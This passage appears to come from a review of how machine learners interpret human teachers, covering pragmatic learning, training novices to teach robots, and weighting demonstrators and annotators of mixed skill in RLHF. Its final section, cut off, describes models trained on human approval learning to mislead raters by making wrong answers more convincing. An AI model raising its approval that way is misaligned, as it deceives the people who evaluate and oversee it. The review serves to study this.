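| Naive teacher, literal learner | 31% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Naive teacher, pragmatic learner | 61% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| Teaching arm, literal learner | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% |
| Teaching arm, pragmatic learner | 69% | 89% | 85% | 97% |

The paper's "pragmatic" learner has no model of the teacher. It receives an extra reward for making its own goals recognizable, then infers the teacher's goal by finding which goal would have made it move the same way. This explains how it could improve even with a naive teacher. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the share of goals it inferred correctly was 30 percentage points higher than the literal learner's when the teacher was naive, and 20 points higher when the teacher was teaching. The result supports training a learner to act distinctively, but is not evidence that a learner benefits from recognizing teaching intent.

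*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) describes a simpler simulation in which the learner does look for signs of teaching. A tutor takes two balls from a bucket that contains mostly purple ones. Some combinations of orange and pink balls produce a sound, while purple balls never do. If the tutor makes improbable choices five times in a row, the learner concludes that the tutor is avoiding purple on purpose and that purple balls don't matter. This inference helped when the tutor was teaching. But a skilled tutor who only wanted to hear the sound would also avoid purple, so the rule can't distinguish teaching from doing the task well.

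Pragmatic learning worked in the text experiment because the learner reasoned about lessons that people had written, and in the bucket simulation because the tutor behaved as the learner expected. Milli and Dragan's learner relied on a general theory of teaching that many of its teachers followed only loosely. A designer who wants a pragmatic learner should therefore first record how people teach the task, and then test the learner on new teachers. Ouyang and Frank didn't run such a test, since their test strings were also among the options they gave the imagined teacher.

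### How untrained people teach machines

People don't always teach a threshold with examples close to either side of it, as an ideal teacher would. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, cite a 2011 study by Khan, Mutlu and Zhu in which people tended to use extreme examples. Someone teaching a robot which objects are light enough to lift might show it a feather and an anvil, which are consistent with nearly every possible threshold. People's choice of examples seems to depend on the task. Extreme examples can make sense, as in the semicircle experiment, but the workers who taught text rules used near misses.

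Zhu, Sun and Howard found that novices also tended to exaggerate when teaching a robot arm to reach a target. The novices drew arrows to show how the arm should move from each position. The intended skill moved the arm a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, so from 50 mm away the correct arrow was 10 mm long. At first, people often drew long arrows pointing at the target. When the robot performed badly, most of those who received no guidance changed the direction of their arrows but not the length. Another person would probably have understood a long arrow as "go over there", but the robot's algorithm treated its length as part of the skill.

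Ho and colleagues found that teachers were strongly inclined to use rewards to communicate what they wanted, as discussed in *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025). A reinforcement learning system is designed only to collect as much reward as possible, and this mismatch can lead to what the researchers call positive reward cycles.

Suppose a robot is four steps from a door. A teacher gives it 1 point for each step towards the door and takes away half a point for each step back. The robot earns 4 points by walking straight there. If it first steps forward and back eight times, it earns another 4 points, and it could repeat this indefinitely. A person would understand the half-point penalty as "not that way". To prevent the cycle, the teacher has to take away at least as much for a step back as they give for a step forward.

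Teachers can also misjudge what the machine is trying to do. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues interviewed nine people as they watched a program learn to cross a simulated frozen lake. One inference was that the program wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward didn't include safety. A teacher who believed this might not think to teach the program caution.

Most experiments give people only one way to teach, such as rewards or demonstrations. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, let people suggest any kind of help. They showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot was cleaning a room without breaking the vases, and the other was pushing a box of medication across a table. After each of the six videos, participants wrote how they would help the robot learn, giving 204 responses in total.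 These included five kinds of signal:

- feedback on whether the robot's behaviour was good or bad
- corrections to what it had just done, such as slowing the arm down
- demonstrations of what it should do
- information, such as a map of the dirt and furniture
- deliberate silence, to let the robot explore or to test whether it had learned the task.

Some participants preferred to change the robot or its surroundings, for example by adding a sensor or removing some of the vases.

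A robot that accepts only rewards can't use most of these suggestions, and it may misinterpret silence. Suppose a teacher praises every improvement and then stays silent once the robot has mastered the task, to avoid disturbing it. A system that records silence as a reward of zero will rate the finished performance below the earlier attempts.

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens studied how people would teach a robot without having them teach one. They wanted to find out what people would do before adapting to a robot's faults, as people tend to in live teaching. The responses therefore show the range of things people think of doing, but people might teach differently once a robot starts responding to them.

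### Showing teachers what the robot has learned

Designers can also help people teach instead of building a learner that interprets them better. The experiments with human learners suggested that teachers would benefit from seeing what the learner had concluded. Sena and Howard tested this with robots in two experiments in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019).

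In the first, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm through a maze by hand. They had to teach it to reach the target from anywhere in a starting area. In one condition they received no feedback, and in another a screen showed the robot's predicted paths from a grid of starting points after each demonstration, with successful paths in green and failures in red.

Sena and Howard measured teaching efficiency, which accounts for how much of the task the robot learned and how many demonstrations it needed. The median rose from 7.6% without feedback to 13.4% with it. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next raised the median only to 14%. They describe the first increase as an improvement of about 180%, but 13.4% is about 1.8 times 7.6%, an improvement of about 76%. Without feedback, people tended to stop too early because they underestimated how many demonstrations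 the robot needed.

In the second experiment, Sena and Howard asked 36 plant nursery workers, whom they describe as experts in sorting plants, to teach a robot to remove a plant from any of 100 positions in a tray. They divided the workers into four groups of nine, and each worker taught the task three times.

| What the teacher saw | Average teaching efficiency | Ambiguous demonstrations in the group |
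|---|---|---|
| No tests until the end of the session | 12.8% | 54 |
| The robot repeating each demonstration | 13.9% | 51 |
| Tests on plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 |
| Tests on five preset plants after each demonstration | 23.5% | 6 |

The preset tests covered the four corners and the centre of the tray, so teachers could see whether the robot had learned to handle positions they hadn't demonstrated. Average efficiency in the group with these tests was about 1.7 times that in the other three groups, which didn't differ much from each other. Seeing the robot repeat a demonstration helped teachers notice when they had picked up the wrong plant, but it didn't help them notice when the robot had failed to generalize.

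All the participants knew how to sort plants, but that skill wasn't enough to make them efficient teachers or to help them recognize which tests would expose the robot's mistakes. Because they all had the skill, the experiment doesn't compare its value with the value of feedback. Efficiency also didn't improve significantly over the three sessions across all the groups combined, so practice alone seems to have helped little.

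Each preset test took about 25 seconds, so running five after every demonstration left time for at most seven demonstrations in a 15-minute session. This may be why teachers in that group left more of the tray uncovered than the others, even though they taught more efficiently overall.

### Training people to teach

Feedback of this kind has to be available whenever someone teaches. Training would be more useful if people could learn to teach on a practice task and then apply those skills to new ones. In an experiment with 32 people, *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) found that scoring novices' demonstrations with a measure from machine teaching improved both the demonstrations and what the robot learned.

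Zhu, Sun and Howard replaced the score with more specific guidance. In a practice task, the researchers know the intended skill and can calculate the correct movement from any position. After a novice drew an arrow, the screen displayed the correct one beside it. Novices practised teaching a robot arm to reach a point for eight rounds, then taught the same skill without guidance. They then taught a skill they hadn't practised, which was to reach a line. A control group did the same exercises without seeing the correct arrows. One experiment used a simulated arm and the other a real arm, with 32 people in each.

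Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, used a similar approach to train people to give rewards. Novices saw a robot's position and its next move, and used a slider to rate the move. The correct rating was

−0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the move²),

with both lengths in millimetres. Suppose the robot is 50 mm from the target. A single 50 mm move that lands on the target scores −50, while staying still scores −25. Most people would presumably praise the first move, especially if they think of a reward as a comment on how well the robot did. But the formula penalizes large moves because they can damage the robot, and the algorithm works out for itself that being near the target leads to better rewards later.

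Ten of the twenty participants received the training, which taught one part of the formula at a time. They first learned that equal distances should get equal ratings, then that the direction of the move doesn't matter, and then how distance and the size of the move each affect the rating.

The table gives the reduction in the robot's error for people who received guidance, compared with their first attempt at each skill.

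| Experiment | Practised skill, last guided round | Practised skill, without guidance | New skill, without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Sun and Howard, simulated arm | 69% | 51% | 50% |
| Zhu, Sun and Howard, real arm | 88% | about 76% | 77% |
| Sun and colleagues, ratings | not reported | 89% | 70%, not significant |

The second column is a better test of what people had learned than the first, because they no longer had guidance. Zhu, Sun and Howard's main figure, a 79% improvement on the practised skill, is the average of the two guided rounds in the first column. The average without guidance is about 64%, calculated from the changes they report. Their control groups improved much less or not at all, so practice doesn't account for the results.

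The evidence that training transfers to new skills is weaker for ratings. On the new skill, people's ratings were 64% closer to the correct ones after training, but the improvement in the robot's performance could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest this is because several ways of moving earn the same total reward on that task, so better ratings don't necessarily lead to a more accurate path. The paper reports a p-value of about 5 in a billion for the improvement in ratings, which is far smaller than a Wilcoxon test can produce with ten people. The test presumably treated each person's eight ratings as independent, so the evidence is less certain than the p-value suggests.

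Sun and colleagues also trained ten more people to demonstrate movements instead of rating them. Demonstrations gave more accurate results in short runs, but ratings gave better results when the robot ran for more than about 2.8 seconds on the practised skill or 0.7 seconds on the new one.

These experiments all used literal learners, so they don't show whether training people works better than building a pragmatic learner. The two approaches could also conflict, because a learner fitted to untrained teachers might misinterpret people who have learned to draw short arrows and penalize large moves. The guidance depends on knowing the correct answer to the practice task. The new skills were also similar to the practised ones, so it isn't clear whether someone who has learned to teach a robot to reach a line would be any better at teaching it to fold laundry.

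A robot can also guide its teacher by choosing which demonstrations to ask for, without a screen that displays the correct answer. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025), the robot starts with one complete demonstration, such as pushing a cube around an obstacle to a target. It first practises from positions close to the target, then from further back along the demonstrated path, prioritising starting points from which it succeeds only some of the time. As training continues, it asks the person for demonstrations from new positions, beginning with easy ones near the target and moving on to harder ones.

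In simulation, this method outperformed three other ways of learning from demonstrations on all four tasks. In a study with 26 people, it took less of the teachers' time and led to fewer failed demonstrations than another method in which the robot asks for help. After the robot stopped choosing the starting positions, people who had taught it in order of difficulty taught better in familiar and unfamiliar situations.

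## Computational experiments with teachers of mixed skill

Robot developers often need more demonstrations than one skilled person can supply, so they pool recordings from people of varying ability. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured how this affects what the robot learns. People controlled simulated robot arms remotely. For each of four tasks, one experienced operator provided 200 demonstrations, and six operators of mixed skill provided 50 each. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

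The simplest method in the study copies the action recorded for each situation. Another method also gives the robot a memory of the preceding moments. The table shows how often the trained robots succeeded.

| Task | Simple copying, one proficient operator | Simple copying, six mixed operators | With memory, one proficient operator | With memory, six mixed operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
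| Put a can in a bin | 95% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Fit a square nut onto a rod | 79% | 53% | 84% | 78% |
| Move a hammer using two arms | 17% | 11% | 71% | 65% |

The group supplied 100 more demonstrations per task, yet neither method did better with the group's data. The gap was larger in some other conditions. When the robot worked from camera images instead of exact object positions, the success rate of the method with memory on the two-arm task fell from 72% to 42% with the group's data. All of these rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested many saved versions of each robot in the simulator and reported the best one.

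Skill may not explain the whole gap, because six people also differ in how they approach a task. Comparing pairs of operators is a fairer test, since each pair supplied 100 demonstrations. On the nut task, simple copying succeeded 59% of the time with data from the experienced pair and 22% with data from the inexperienced pair. When the copying method had memory, the rates were 66% and 39%.

Weak demonstrations can still be useful. Adding the inexperienced pair's data to the experienced pair's raised the success rate of learning with memory from 66% to 73%, but lowered that of simple copying from 59% to 47%. Developers who discard everything from weaker operators may therefore lose useful data, which is a reason to look for ways to weight each operator's data instead.

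### Estimating skill from agreement

Mandlekar and colleagues knew which operators were experienced. Developers often know only who supplied each demonstration or label, so they have to estimate skill from how far people agree. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene introduced an influential way of doing this in 1979. In outline, the learner:

1. guesses the correct answer to each question, for example by majority vote
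2. scores each labeller by how often they agree with those answers
3. works out the answers again, giving more weight to labellers with higher scores
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the scores settle.

Suppose Asha, Ben and Carl answer the same 1,000 two-choice questions. Asha and Ben are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, while Carl guesses. On average, Asha and Ben agree on 820 questions and are both right on 810 of them. They disagree on the other 180, where Carl's guess decides the majority vote.

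| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | After reweighting once | After reweighting twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 90% | 91% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| Ben | 90% | 91% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| Carl | 50% | 59% | 51.9% | 50.4% |

Carl's first score is too high because he helps choose the answers the learner scores him against. Whenever he breaks a tie, he automatically agrees with the majority. Reweighting corrects this. A labeller with an estimated accuracy of q gets a weight of ln(q / (1 − q)), which is 2.31 for Asha and Ben in the first round and 0.36 for Carl. If Carl disagrees with both of them, the learner still assigns a 98.6% probability to their answer.

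The procedure doesn't make the answers more accurate in this example. The majority vote is right on 900 questions, and the labels give no way to determine the correct answers to the 180 on which Asha and Ben disagree. But the procedure does identify those 180 as uncertain, and if the learner drops them, about 98.8% of the remaining answers are correct.

If Asha were better than Ben, Carl's labels wouldn't help the learner discover this, because his guesses agree with each of them equally often. The learner would need a third labeller who wasn't just guessing.

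### When labellers share a mistake

The procedure depends on labellers making different mistakes. Now suppose that Asha is always right, while Ben and Carl are right on 700 questions but share a mistaken belief that affects the other 300. For example, both may think that rinsing raw chicken makes it safer.

The majority is wrong on all 300 questions. Ben and Carl agree with it every time, so they score 100%, while Asha scores 70%. Reweighting then gives Ben and Carl even more influence, and the scores stop changing immediately, with Asha, the only reliable labeller, ranked last. More questions of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answers.

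The learner can't tell from these labels alone who made the mistakes, because the labels would be exactly the same if Ben and Carl were always right and Asha had made 300 mistakes. To find out, it needs outside evidence, such as a few answers from a trusted expert.

### Estimating skill from actions

Demonstrators rarely face exactly the same situation, so a learner usually can't count their votes. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, replace the majority answer with a shared policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. They model demonstrator i as someone who follows this policy part of the time and otherwise acts at random:

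P(action a in state s) = ρ × π(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

Here π is the shared policy and ρ is the demonstrator's expertise, between 0 and 1. If the policy always selects the same one of four possible actions, a demonstrator with ρ = 0.6 takes that action with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The method adjusts the policy and its estimate of each demonstrator's expertise together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

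Expertise can also depend on the state. The method then learns which skills each state requires and which skills each demonstrator has, so it can model one person as good at washing dishes but poor at vacuuming.

The same behavior can still have more than one explanation. If everyone at a fork goes left 70% of the time, they may all be experts following a policy that goes left 70% of the time, or the best policy may be to always go left and they all have an expertise of 0.4. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can identify the best policy under certain conditions, including that the learner already knows which skills each state requires.

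The new method did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. In one simulated test, a program had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles, with a maximum reward of 1. When nine of the ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random, ordinary imitation scored 0.18 and the new method scored 0.91. But when all ten followed the expert policy 99% of the time, ordinary imitation still scored 0.63, compared with 0.94 for the new method. Much of the benefit in this task therefore came from something other than telling experts from novices, perhaps from ignoring the occasional random action.

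The results with real people raise a similar doubt. Beliaev and colleagues used the nut-fitting demonstrations from Mandlekar's six operators to compare their method with an imitation method that has memory.

| Operators in the data | Average gain in success rate |
|---|---|
| One pair of similar skill | 7.4 points |
| Two pairs of different skill | 3.8 points |
| All six | 0 points |

The method helped least when the operators differed most in skill, although a method that works by telling skilled people from unskilled ones should help most in that case. The larger groups also supplied more data, which may have left less room for improvement. The experiment therefore supports the method but doesn't show that its estimates of skill caused the improvement.

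Beliaev and colleagues tested those estimates on human chess games. They divided players into five groups by rating and gave the learner endgames with only kings and pawns, without giving it the rules. The estimated expertise rose with rating, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, though the top two groups differed by only 0.0001.

### Very weak demonstrators

Mistakes are often more systematic than random actions. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that all demonstrators draw their actions from the same good policy and the same poor one, but in different proportions. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator supplied each action.

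If one demonstrator takes good actions 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, a good action has a 90% chance of coming from the first demonstrator, and a poor action has a 10% chance. The classifier's guess about who took an action therefore indicates how good the action is. These percentages aren't known in advance, so the method starts with random ones and alternates between scoring the actions and recalculating each demonstrator's share of good ones.

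This separates the actions into two groups but doesn't show which group is good. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check the labels on five actions, and they reverse all the labels if most of those five are wrong. Checking one action worked about as well as checking five. The learner then practises in a simulator, using the scores as its reward and refining them while it practises.

Pan and colleagues simulated all the demonstrators. For each of two tests, they created six demonstrators by mixing good actions from a fully trained program with poor ones from an early version of it. The share of good actions ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other.

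| Training method, four-legged walking task | Reward, skill from 0.1 to 0.9 | Reward, skill from 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 6,085 | 5,932 |
| Beliaev and colleagues | 1,428 | 1,377 |
| Best other method using all the data | 1,744 | 1,473 |
| Training only on the good actions | 5,660 | 5,542 |

On three more tasks, the method also beat the other methods that used all the data. In the low range, however, training only on the good actions did better on those tasks. The comparison is unfavourable to Beliaev's method, which treats mistakes as random and has no chance to practise.

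Pan's estimates of skill were almost exact in the wide range but too high in the low one. On the four-legged task, demonstrators with true values of 0.05 and 0.15 received estimates of about 0.15 and 0.25, which still ranked them correctly. At first, only 52% of the actions the method labelled good were good, but practice and relabelling raised this to 98%.

During practice, the method treats a fixed share of the data as good. Pan and colleagues set this share to the true average, which a developer would normally have to estimate. Overestimating it slightly would undo much of the benefit. When they set it to 0.15 instead of the correct 0.1, the reward on the four-legged task fell from 5,932 to 3,663, and at 0.2 it fell to 1,757.

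The assumption of one shared good policy is also strong. If four operators pick up a nut from the left and two pick it up from the right, a learner that expects a single good method may treat the smaller group as unskilled, even if all six succeed. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning to Discern* that, for this reason, expertise cannot even in principle be estimated without some outside judgement of quality.

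Their alternative starts with a small set of demonstrations that someone has already sorted by quality. The learner compares short segments from these demonstrations, learns to rank them, and selects the best of the unsorted demonstrations. On the nut task, with Mandlekar's real operators, it identified 43 of the top 50 demonstrations when the same people had supplied both the sorted and unsorted sets.

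### Weighting the people who label data

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that choose from a fixed list of labels. The model's own prediction replaces the shared policy, and each annotator has an expertise value β, the share of their labels that come from knowledge rather than guessing. This β differs from the one in the Boltzmann formula.

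The formula reduces the influence of surprising labels from weak annotators. Suppose there are four options, and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.1. If an annotator with β = 0.9 chooses that option, the label has 78% of its usual effect on the model. If an annotator with β = 0.1 chooses it, the label has 4% of its usual effect, because it was probably a guess.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method with real crowd workers on four datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the medium-sized model when each item had one label.

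| Task | Ignoring who gave the label | REALM | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.7% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| Toxicity of Wikipedia comments | 63.7% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 84.2% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 62.1% | 62.5% | 70.2% |

The last dataset was a control, since its annotators were trained raters of similar quality. The researchers kept only the most and least accurate annotators in each dataset, such as the best 150 and worst 150 of 4,048 for the Wikipedia attacks. This exaggerates the differences in skill, so the gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary workforce.

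In simulations, Ghiasvand and colleagues could compare annotators' estimated expertise with their true expertise. With three annotators, the correlation between the true and estimated rankings was 0.87 or 1.00, depending on the group. A correlation of 0.87 was the highest possible for groups with two equally skilled annotators. With five or ten annotators, the correlations ranged from 0.82 to 1.00.

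The estimates were much less accurate on two-choice questions. In one group, a simulated annotator who was right 90% of the time received a β of 0.28, which implies an accuracy of 64%. Someone guessing between two options is right half the time, so each correct answer is weaker evidence of skill.

That group also contained two annotators who were right only 10% of the time, so most of the labels were wrong. The largest model scored 26% when trained without regard to who had supplied each label, and 76% with REALM. The labels alone weren't enough to determine which annotator to believe. REALM probably worked because the language model had already learned enough to favour the right answers before this training began.

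Dawid and Skene's older method, which relies on agreement between annotators, lacked this advantage. In another simulation, the same three annotators labelled every question in a four-choice science quiz. A model trained on the method's answers scored 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while REALM scored 57%.

### Comparisons on which annotators disagree

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the agreement method to the comparisons used to train chatbots. Annotators can prefer either reply or call a tie. For each annotator, the method estimates how often they give each answer when the true preference is for the first reply, the second, or neither. It can therefore detect someone who calls a tie whenever the choice is difficult.

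The method then reduces the weight of disputed comparisons. Under the paper's basic scaling, a comparison gets a weight of about 0.88 if five equally reliable annotators all prefer the same reply, and about 0.51 if they split three to two.

Huang and colleagues used two datasets of real human judgements. One contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. Their average reliability was 0.65, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. Many of the lowest scores belonged to people who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

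For one chatbot trained on this dataset, the method raised the win rate against a reference model on difficult questions from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 42.5%, and removing the weighting of disputed comparisons lowered it to 45.4%, so the estimates contributed more. A second chatbot's win rate on the same test fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with the method.

The method also changed which comparisons the chatbot learned from. A simple average of the annotators' votes produced ties in 12% of cases, while the new method inferred ties in 29% and removed them. As with Asha and Ben, some of the benefit may come from recognizing unsettled questions.

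The second dataset supports this interpretation. It doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the judgements listed first as one person's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. The method still raised the first chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on a conversation test by 3.0 points, compared with 2.8 points on the dataset with real identities. They conclude that the positions capture real differences in how people annotated. The result also suggests that a method can help without identifying exactly who is reliable.

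### Teachers who are consistently wrong

A teacher who always gives the wrong answer is more useful than one who guesses, provided the learner knows the answers are wrong. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each teacher a trust value α, which replaces β in the Boltzmann formula and can be negative. If one behaviour is better than another by 2 points, a teacher with α = 1 prefers the better one 88% of the time, one with α = 0 does so half the time, and one with α = −1 does so 12% of the time. The learner can therefore reverse the last teacher's answers.

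Reversing every sign leaves the predictions unchanged, as with Liu and colleagues' rationality scores, so we can't tell from the data who is honest. Hosseini and colleagues use the majority to decide. They start with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for everything, so the first update works like a vote.

The learner found the right reward in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable teachers and one adversary, but in none of the runs with one reliable teacher and three adversaries. When it began with large random rewards, it succeeded in only 36% of the runs with three reliable teachers, because its initial judgments of the teachers depended on those arbitrary values.

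The teachers in the robot experiments were also simulated. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target, and one of the four teachers tended to prefer the worse behaviour. The new method succeeded about 85% of the time, while a standard method that treated all teachers as equally reliable stayed near zero. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the reward was 263 with two reliable teachers and three guessers, and 533 when an adversary replaced one of the guessers.

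Negative trust fits a saboteur or someone who has misread the rating scale, because both have to recognize the better behaviour to be wrong so reliably. Ben and Carl are different because they shared a mistaken belief about raw chicken but were right about everything else. A single trust value per person can't describe someone who is reliable on most subjects and consistently wrong on one.

### Choosing which teacher to ask

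When teachers differ in skill, a learner may be able to choose which ones to learn from. As Hosseini and colleagues describe, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) developed a way to pick the teacher whose answer would be most valuable, assuming the learner already knows how reliable each teacher is. Freedman and colleagues (2026) extended the problem to a learner that must also infer the teachers' characteristics.

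The most reliable teacher isn't always the best one to ask. Suppose the delivery firm from the earlier example knows that the motorway is better than the back road, but not whether it is better by 1 point or 3. The firm would learn almost nothing by asking the driver with β = 10, who would almost always choose the motorway in either case. If the driver with β = 1 chooses the back road, the probability that the gap is 1 rises from 50% to 85%. If the firm doesn't know which route is better, it should ask the more reliable driver.

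A learner that doesn't know how reliable its teachers are may also benefit from asking questions it can already answer, because the replies help it judge how far to trust each teacher's later answers. Suppose a new teacher is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or to be guessing between two options. One correct answer raises the probability that the teacher is skilled to 64%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 17%.

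### Learners that outperform their demonstrators

An imitator can do better than the people it learns from if it combines their strengths. Beliaev and colleagues tested this with three simulated demonstrators and three grid tasks in a row, such as unlocking a door and passing through a gap in a wall of lava. Each demonstrator was an expert at one task and poor at the other two.

| How often demonstrators acted well outside their speciality | Best demonstrator's reward | Learner's reward |
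|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The learner benefited from knowing what each demonstrator was good at. When the demonstrators were competent at everything, the learner had few of their weaknesses to correct, and its own errors made it slightly worse than the best of them.

Averaging can have a similar effect even when nobody has a speciality. In a chess position with five possible moves, for example, each player might find the best move 60% of the time and choose each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that reproduces these percentages plays no better than the players do, but one that always picks their most common move is right every time, because their mistakes are spread across the other four moves.

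This fails when the players make the same mistake. If 60% of them choose a tempting capture and only 10% find the best move, the imitator always makes the capture. Suppose 80 out of 100 positions are of the first kind and 20 offer a tempting capture. The players choose correctly in 50% of positions on average and the imitator in 80%. If 90 offer a tempting capture, the players are right 15% of the time and the imitator 10%. The imitator therefore removes individual slips but repeats common mistakes more often than the players do.

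Averaging can also go wrong when people succeed in different ways. If half the drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average action is to drive straight into it. Mandlekar and colleagues found signs of this problem with their six operators. On the two-arm task, a robot that predicted a single action at each moment had a success rate 58% lower than one that could represent several possible actions.

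### When showing looks like low skill

All of these methods infer skill from behaviour, and most compare it with what an efficient performer would do. A deliberately inefficient teacher can therefore look incompetent. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, people looped over safe coloured tiles when showing a task to others, and these detours helped both human observers and a standard learning algorithm.

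Beliaev's formula could instead count the loops as a lack of skill. Suppose the shared policy always takes the shortest route and there are four possible moves. Someone who follows that policy on 12 of 20 steps gets an estimated expertise of 0.47, while someone who goes straight to the goal gets 1. The learner would therefore give less weight to the person whose route revealed more about the tiles. If most of the demonstrators were teaching, the shared policy might include the loops, and the efficient walkers would look unskilled.

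Pan's method would have trouble at a different step. It could separate the teachers' detours from the direct routes without knowing the purpose of either. But if the expert judged the detours by how well they reached the goal, they would end up in the group of bad actions.

Mandlekar and colleagues found that their weaker operators took longer to complete the tasks, so slowness can be a sign of low skill. But an instructor may also slow down so that a learner can follow. Kuhar and colleagues' method could in principle learn to tell these cases apart, because it starts from human judgements of quality. However, the judgements in their main experiment reflected how well the operators carried out the task, so they gave the method no basis for ranking a clear explanation above a quick performance.

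Mandlekar and colleagues included one dataset in which a real operator performed badly on purpose. From each of 100 starting positions, the operator put a can in the bin once and threw it outside once. Imitation with memory succeeded 70% of the time when trained on these recordings, and 99% when trained on 100 ordinary demonstrations by the experienced pair. The best method, which also used information about which attempts had succeeded, reached 75%. An overall skill score for the operator couldn't have helped, because the same person gave both kinds of demonstration, but a note of what each recording was meant to show would have been enough to separate the good demonstrations from the bad.

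## Evidence from the annotators who train language models

Mandlekar's robots learned from six operators whose experience the researchers knew. Chatbots learn from much larger groups of annotators, whom developers have recruited in different ways. In 2022, OpenAI researchers led by Long Ouyang hired contractors to write and compare replies for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers tested applicants partly on how often their judgements matched the team's own. Coyne (2026) reports in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that agreement below 75% counted against an applicant. The researchers also answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

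In 2022, Anthropic researchers led by Yuntao Bai let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The researchers chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped a large, varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller set checked more carefully. That same year, DeepMind researchers asked annotators narrower questions, such as whether a reply broke a rule against offering financial advice.

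A test of agreement with researchers selects people who think like them, whether or not the researchers are right. Suppose a laboratory tests applicants on 100 food safety questions and has the wrong answer to 30 of them. A food scientist who answers every question correctly agrees with the laboratory on 70 and falls below a 75% cut-off, while an applicant who shares all of the laboratory's misconceptions agrees on all 100 and passes.

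Some developers now pay specialists. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) tests reward models that judge answers about text and images. Its developers hired specialists in mathematics and 30 university subjects through Surge AI, an annotation company, at $250 an hour. For some tasks, the developers kept a reference answer only if specialists judged it fully correct. These labels are used to score reward models, not to train a chatbot.

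Language models make some of the comparisons too. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a model judges which of two replies follows them better. Coyne points out that the developers' views enter through the principles. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of people chooses the principles instead.

### Agreement and its effect on the trained model

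Developers often check annotators by how often they agree with one another or with a reference answer, but this rate gives little information about what a model will learn from them. For example, doctors and lay annotators could compare the same 1,000 pairs of medical replies, agree on 800, and still teach a model different things.

If the other 200 are scattered slips by the lay annotators, they still choose the better reply about four times in five on every topic. A reward model trained on their labels will rank the replies correctly, though it will underestimate how much better the good ones are. But if all 200 concern drug interactions, where the lay annotators kept choosing the more reassuring reply, the reward model will learn to favour reassurance on that topic, even though overall agreement is still 80%.

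Better labels can produce a better model. In Ghiasvand and colleagues' experiment on personal attacks, a model trained on correct labels was clearly more accurate than one trained on ordinary crowd labels. This result covers only one task, and it doesn't establish that people with relevant qualifications would have supplied correct labels.

Specialists don't always agree with one another. *Multimodal RewardBench* describes reaching high agreement about correctness and preference as a significant challenge. The paper concerns label quality, so it can't show how much a chatbot would gain from specialist training data.

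### When raters approve convincing wrong answers

A model that learns from approval can improve its score by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to notice. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Raters therefore approve 65% of its answers overall. That figure rises to 75% if the model becomes right 70% of the time, or if its accuracy stays the same but raters approve 60% of its wrong answers.

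In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They used reinforcement learning to train one model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another that wrote programs. People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

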